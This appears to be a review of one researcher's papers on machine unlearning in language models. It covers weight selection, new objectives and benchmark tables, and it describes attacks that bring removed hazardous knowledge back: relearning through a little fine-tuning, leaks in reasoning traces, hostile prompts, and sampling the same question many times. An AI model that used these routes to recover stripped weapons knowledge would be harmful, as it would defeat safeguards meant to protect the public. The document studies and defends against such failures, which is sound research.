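They used a γ of one millionth for TOFU and WMDP, and 10,000 for Harry Potter. At such extreme values, one part of the formula probably determines most of the ranking. They argue that a small γ suits tasks whose retain set resembles the original training data, because the model is then already near a minimum of the retain loss.

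WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute size of their scores, updates the highest-scoring ones and freezes the rest. The best results usually came from updating 80% to 95% of the weights, so WAGLE identifies a minority of weights that are better left alone rather than a small store of memories to erase. In the Llama 2 chat model, it selected more of the weights in the feed-forward layers and in the parts of the attention layers that carry content forward, and fewer of those that determine which words attend to which. Calculating the scores took about four minutes, compared with 30 for the unlearning itself.

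The table compares ordinary unlearning, which updates every weight, with WAGLE. On TOFU, forgetting and retention are averages of several measures. On WMDP, forgetting is the share of hazardous questions the model gets wrong (guessing would give 0.75), and retention is accuracy on MMLU.

| Task and loss | Forgetting, all weights | Forgetting, WAGLE | Retention, all weights | Retention, WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
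| TOFU, GradDiff | 0.516 | 0.535 | 0.812 | 0.813 |
| TOFU, NPO | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.562 | 0.619 |
| TOFU, PO | 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.889 | 0.894 |
| WMDP, GradDiff | 0.656 | 0.687 | 0.446 | 0.553 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.687 | 0.703 | 0.375 | 0.503 |

WAGLE improved every pair of scores, but the gains in forgetting were small. Its main benefit was retention on WMDP, where it preserved 11 to 13 points of general knowledge. Choosing weights at random didn't bring this benefit on TOFU, where it lowered retention to 0.423 with NPO. This is good evidence that WAGLE's weight scores help identify which weights to protect.

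The baseline was weak, however. For each task, Jia and colleagues tuned the share of weights that WAGLE updates, but they kept λ at 1 throughout. On TOFU, NPO kept 53% accuracy on the retain set without WAGLE and 59% with it. In the SOUL experiments, on the same model and task, NPO with AdamW and a λ of 5 kept 81%, with almost the same forget accuracy. Other settings may also have differed, but raising λ might have preserved more accuracy on the retain set than choosing the weights did.

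### SimNPO and BLUR: changing the objective

SimNPO addresses a flaw in NPO's comparison with the original model. Chongyu Fan, whom Jia mentored, was one of three equal first authors, and Jia was fourth. Fan and colleagues point out that NPO weakens its push once an answer has become much less likely than it was, even if the model knew that answer very well and still remembers it. At the start of training, the push is also equally strong for every example, however easy it is to forget. SimNPO removes the original model from the formula and adjusts for the answer's length, |y|, counted in tokens (words or parts of words):

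$$\ell_{SimNPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$$

Forget quality, the standard TOFU measure, is 1 when a statistical test finds no difference from the retrained model. In one test, the model had seen only half of the forget set in training. NPO scored 0.00 on that half and 0.47 on the other, while SimNPO scored 0.70 on both. On the ordinary 5% task, SimNPO raised forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99, with usefulness almost unchanged at 0.58. SimNPO's results were less convincing on MUSE's news articles. The model's answers to questions about the forgotten articles had an average word overlap with the correct answers of 44.84 out of 100, compared with 56.93 after NPO and 33.32 for the retrained model.

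Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, keep the existing losses but stop adding their gradients together. On MUSE they found that the forget and retain gradients point in conflicting directions during most of an NPO run, so steps that preserve knowledge partly undo the forgetting. BLUR subtracts the conflicting part from the retain gradient:

$$u = \gamma g_f + g_r - \frac{\langle g_f, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\, g_f$$

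Suppose the forget gradient is (1, 0) and the retain gradient is (−0.5, 1). A weighted sum with λ = 3 gives (−0.5, 3), which would make the model remember more of what it should forget. BLUR removes the retain gradient's −0.5 component and uses (γ, 1), which always makes progress on forgetting when γ is positive and the step is small. Reisizadeh and colleagues published the method at EACL in March 2026, listing Reisizadeh and Jia as equal contributors.

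On the 10% TOFU task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, BLUR raised NPO's forget quality from 0.08 to 0.91 and its usefulness from 0.51 to 0.55. On MUSE's news articles, it lowered the score for forgotten knowledge from 43.9 to 29.0 and raised the score for retained knowledge from 37.5 to 46.7. The retrained model scored 33.1 and 55.0, so BLUR removed slightly too much and still lost some knowledge it should have kept. BLUR did not improve privacy, scoring 109.5 to NPO's 109.4 on a scale where 0 matches the retrained model and a large positive or negative score means the model reveals the forgotten data.

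### How the 2024 methods compare with later ones

In 2024, SOUL and WAGLE showed that the optimizer and the choice of which weights to update can greatly change the outcome of unlearning, even when the loss stays the same. Until then, most researchers had focused on designing losses. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the largest gains came where the baseline was weak.

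The main experiments for SimNPO and BLUR don't compare them with SOUL or WAGLE. A rough comparison is possible on WMDP, because Jia and colleagues and Reisizadeh and colleagues both used the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. The table also includes RMU, a method released with WMDP that scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text.

| Method | Hazardous biology (%) | Hazardous cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
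|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| GradDiff with WAGLE | 32.2 | 30.4 | 55.3 |
| SimNPO | 41.6 | 32.2 | 47.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| BLUR with NPO | 27.6 | 26.5 | 48.4 |
| BLUR with RMU's losses | 26.9 | 26.6 | 57.0 |

BLUR with RMU's losses scores close to chance on the hazardous questions and loses only about one point on MMLU. WAGLE does slightly worse than plain RMU in all three columns. Small differences between the papers' results mean little, because plain NPO got 33.2% of the biology questions right in WAGLE's experiments and 42.5% in BLUR's.

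Other researchers have also moved away from the weighted sum. In *OFMU*, Asif and Amiri (2026) separate forgetting from an outer step that restores usefulness, and they report better trade-offs than earlier methods on image and language tasks. SOUL's optimizer and WAGLE's weight selection could in principle be combined with such objectives. Reisizadeh and colleagues list higher-order optimization, which SOUL uses, as future work for BLUR.

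## Unlearning as a safety tool, and whether the forgetting lasts

Methods such as SOUL and WAGLE make a model safer only if the dangerous knowledge stays gone. Jia co-wrote the best-known argument for using unlearning as a safety tool, and several of the papers that show where it fails.

### The case for unlearning

The case appears in Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. Jia is third of its 14 authors, so the views in it are those of the whole group. Jia calls it a position paper on his home page. It reviews other people's experiments and bases its argument on them.

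Liu and colleagues define LLM unlearning much as SOUL does, but add that it must be efficient. They distinguish two uses, the first of which is to remove the influence of data for privacy or copyright reasons. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission called for WW International to destroy the model behind a weight-loss app because it contained children's health information collected illegally. Unlearning might have removed the effect of that data and left the rest of the model intact.

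The other use of unlearning is to make a model safer by removing abilities. The targets include toxic or discriminatory output, instructions for building weapons, common false beliefs, and hidden triggers that an attacker has planted. Liu and colleagues present unlearning as a cheaper alternative to the standard alignment method, which trains a model on human judgements of its answers. The standard method needs good answers, which companies often pay people to write, while unlearning needs only bad ones, which users and testers already report. The saving is plausible for offensive replies but less so for hazardous knowledge, because reported answers cover only a little of what a model knows about a subject.

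Liu and colleagues expect unlearning to become a routine part of managing a model, whether before, during or after alignment. They say developers must define what is in scope for unlearning and test hard cases on both sides of that boundary. A model should not reveal an unlearned fact when someone paraphrases the question, splits it into steps or asks in another language, and unlearning economics should leave its knowledge of econometrics intact. Evaluators should test the model with adversarial attacks as well as ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues also warn that prompts or filters around an unchanged model may give a false sense of security.

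Jia's home page makes the link to safety more simply, listing "Machine Unlearning and AI Alignment" as a single research area. He describes its aim as bringing generative models into line with human ethical standards, partly through better selective removal of data. The two ideas are separable, though, because alignment mostly concerns what a model tends to do, while unlearning concerns what it is able to do. Removing information about making pathogens from a model makes it safe on that subject even if someone persuades it to help, but only if the information is really gone.

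### How removed knowledge comes back

*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023; presented at ECCV 2024) was an early warning that image generators made safe by unlearning could still produce unsafe images. Much of the same team then proposed a defence in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024). The defence, AdvUnlearn, trains the model against hostile prompts while it unlearns. This badly damaged image quality at first, so the team added a term that preserves quality on ordinary prompts. They got the best results by changing only the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, and the same encoder also worked in other generators.

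Unlearned language models are also vulnerable to relearning, in which a little more training brings removed knowledge back. Someone may do this deliberately with a small sample of the forgotten material, or a company may do it by accident when adapting the model to a harmless task. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further.

Any model can learn from new examples, so some recovery would be unsurprising. Recovery counts against unlearning when the model regains knowledge that the new examples don't contain. For example, if training on school maths problems, which include no virology, brings back answers about viruses, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along.

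### Training against the worst small change

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as an attack on the weights. Jia and Chongyu Fan were equal first authors. Their approach resembles the adversarial training in Jia's earlier robustness research, except that the adversary alters the model instead of its input:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

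δ is a change to the weights, and ρ is the greatest length it may have. The inner step finds the small change that most undoes the forgetting. The outer step then looks for weights at which even that change does little harm. This is the same structure as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing technique that other researchers developed to help models cope with new data.

Solving the inner problem exactly would be too slow, so Fan and colleagues use a linear approximation. The worst change then points along the gradient of the forget loss, and the forget term becomes roughly

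$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2$$

Suppose one set of weights has a forget loss of 1.0 and a gradient of length 50, while another has a loss of 1.1 and a gradient of length 5. Ordinary unlearning favors the first because its loss is lower. With ρ at 0.01, SAM scores them 1.5 and 1.15, so it favors the second, where a small change to the weights affects the loss less.

The main test used the Zephyr model and the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. The table gives the share of questions the model got wrong, before and after one round of training on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set. Guessing would get 0.75 of them wrong, and the original model gets about 0.36 wrong.

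| Method | Before relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| NPO with random noise | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Relearning from 60 examples reversed plain NPO almost completely. With SAM, about nine-tenths of the forgetting remained after 20 examples but only about a quarter after 60, so SAM slows relearning more than it prevents it. Raising ρ does not easily fix this, because at 0.1 the perturbations interfered with unlearning itself. All four models had also lost a lot of general knowledge, scoring well below the original model's MMLU score of about 0.58. RMU, the method that scrambles internal representations, kept a score of 0.57 but resisted relearning less well than NPO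 with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers, while an attacker can change them all.

On MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books, models trained with SAM recalled less after relearning than models trained with NPO alone. Models recovered exact passages more readily than general facts. SAM also helped when the extra training used unrelated data, and with it, one type of hostile prompt did not weaken the forgetting at all. Plain NPO was vulnerable to such prompts because it had barely changed the first few words of the model's answers.

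*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) offers some outside support for the approach. It found that SAM improves unlearning and makes it harder to detect which data a model was trained on, though this is a different test from relearning.

### Making forgetting survive ordinary fine-tuning

SAM prepares for an attacker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2025 paper with Jia as third author, start from the company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes. They add a penalty to the usual unlearning objective ℓ_u:

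$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,\ell(w\circ\theta; D)\rVert_2^2$$

D is an ordinary dataset, by default the school maths problems in GSM8K. The number w multiplies the model's output and stays fixed at 1. The gradient with respect to w measures how much the error on D would change if w moved slightly. The penalty pushes this gradient towards zero, so later training on similar problems should disturb the model less. But w is one number and real fine-tuning changes billions of weights, so a zero gradient for w guarantees little by itself.

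The penalty worked well. The next table again shows the share of hazardous biology questions the model got wrong. The fine-tuning column averages results across six ordinary tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. The relearning column uses 60 examples from the forget set. In this comparison, Wang and colleagues tested the SAM versions only on relearning.

| Method | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After relearning |
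|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.56 | – | 0.54 |
| NPO with invariance | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | – | 0.60 |
| RMU with invariance | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of RMU's effect, even though none of the six tasks involved biology. With the invariance penalty, nearly all of the effect survived, and the model learned the new tasks about as well as without it. The protection extended to tasks that were not used in the penalty. Adding two more datasets to the penalty did not help further, perhaps because they placed conflicting demands on the model. On MUSE's news articles, the model's score for word-for-word recall was 58.40 before unlearning and 2.53 after NPO. Fine-tuning on a commonsense task raised it to 57.27. With the penalty, the score stayed at zero.

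SAM did better against deliberate relearning. Wang and colleagues reply that SAM is designed for that particular attack, while their method gets its protection from unrelated data. It is unclear how much SAM protects. In Wang and colleagues' test, the score for NPO with SAM fell only from 0.56 to 0.54 after 60 examples, while in the test by Fan and colleagues it fell from 0.74 to 0.45. Both teams used the same model, but Wang and colleagues' version had forgotten much less before relearning.

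The penalty adds a manageable amount of computing time. Unlearning with it took about two hours on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which scored 0.70 after fine-tuning, compared with 15 minutes and 0.61 for plain NPO. Another method, TAR, which simulates later tampering during training, also reached 0.70 but took about five days.

### Knowledge left in the reasoning

In reasoning models, knowledge can also survive in the written steps before the answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that a model could answer a hazardous question incorrectly while its reasoning still pointed to the right option. Jia was fourth author of the paper, *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, which was presented at EMNLP 2025.

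They had another language model read the reasoning and count it as a leak if it supported the correct answer, ruled out a wrong one or added relevant facts. Telling the model to skip its reasoning barely helped, since it often reasoned anyway. Their method, R²MU, extends RMU and scrambles the model's internal representations of both hazardous material and its reasoning about that material. Another term keeps its representation of mathematical reasoning unchanged.

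These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last column averages two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test.

| Method | Hazardous answers correct (%) | Reasoning that leaks (%) | Maths and science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.82 | 72.49 | 52.74 |
| RMU | 30.71 | 19.71 | 49.47 |
| R²MU without the maths term | 32.44 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
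| R²MU | 30.87 | 1.02 | 52.63 |

RMU and R²MU look equally good if only the final answers are checked, but only R²MU also removed the targeted knowledge from the model's reasoning. Without the maths term, R²MU would have destroyed the model's ability to solve problems. Even with that term, it reduced general knowledge about as much as RMU did, with the MMLU score falling from 53.00% to 46.36%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the forgetting survives attacks or further training. This is a large gap, because fine-tuning easily reversed RMU in the invariance experiments. Researchers were still developing new methods to address leakage in October 2026, when *REDaCT* aimed to stop reasoning models from revealing forgotten information or letting a reader reconstruct it from their reasoning.

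### Asking the same question many times

Relearning requires access to the weights, but *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) showed that forgotten answers can also surface when someone just repeats a question. Jia is not an author, but the paper's authors include his supervisor and Hadi Reisizadeh, who led BLUR with Jia. ICML 2026 accepted the paper, according to OptimAI Lab (2026), a research group whose members worked on both *Leak@k* and BLUR.

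Most unlearning tests make the model choose its likeliest next word at every step, which always produces the same answer. Deployed chatbots usually pick words at random according to their probabilities. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the forgotten answer, the standard test will never show it. But someone who asks 128 times has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. The new measure captures this:

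$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

S_j is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the j-th answer reveals the forgotten fact. The measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. The table shows results for forgetting 10% of TOFU's invented authors in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
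| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR with NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods offer only an illusion of forgetting. But the retrained model, in the second row of the table, never saw the answers and still scores 0.622 after 128 tries, so much of the apparent leakage must be lucky guessing. One of their examples asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts. NPO leaks more than the retrained model, which is evidence of incomplete forgetting, while BLUR leaks less.

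Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the problem further, since a model picking at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. Open-ended answers on WMDP are more useful evidence, and RMU's leakage rose with repeated sampling there too. NPO leaked nothing in that test only because its answers were gibberish.

Their remedy, RULE, repeatedly queries the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing answers to the forget set. On TOFU, it nearly eliminated leakage without harming what the model should keep. On MUSE's news articles, RULE with NPO still scored 0.68 after 128 tries, compared with 0.79 for BLUR. RULE's near-zero score on TOFU, like SOUL's very low ones, is a flaw if the aim is to match a retrained model, but a developer removing weapons knowledge would accept it.

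Providers can reduce the risk by limiting the model to its most probable words. On TOFU, leakage barely increased under a strict limit, no matter how many times the researchers asked. But anyone running an open-weight model can remove the limit.

These failures have led some researchers to question the field's vocabulary. The ICML 2026 position-paper track included "The Term 'Machine Unlearning' Is Overused in LLMs", which *TULIP* (2026) cites. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as in its early stages, with its definition and evaluation still unsettled.

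### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

Developers could instead filter hazardous documents out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper cited in *RA$^2$* (2026), states in its full title that such filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight LLMs". This is plausible because prompting or maths training cannot bring back knowledge that a model never had. An attacker would have to teach the model the subject, which takes more data than restoring knowledge it had already learned.

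But filtering can't repair a model that already exists or satisfy a customer who asks for deletion after training. Like unlearning, it also faces the problem of telling hazardous biology from ordinary biology. And a filtered model may still be able to use hazardous text that someone pastes into the prompt.

Developers could also keep the documents but train the model to concentrate what it learns from them in one part of the weights, which they could then delete. Liu and colleagues also favour localization, but by finding the relevant weights after training. WAGLE's results suggest that an ordinary model doesn't keep such knowledge in a small part of its weights, so pretraining would have to confine it to one.

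### Jia's 2026 publications

BLUR is Jia's only known paper from 2026, but the dblp page *Jinghan Jia* lists its preprint under June 2025, before his selection for the Anthropic fellowship. Anthropic fellows carry out an empirical project, but Jia is not an author of any known paper from the programme.
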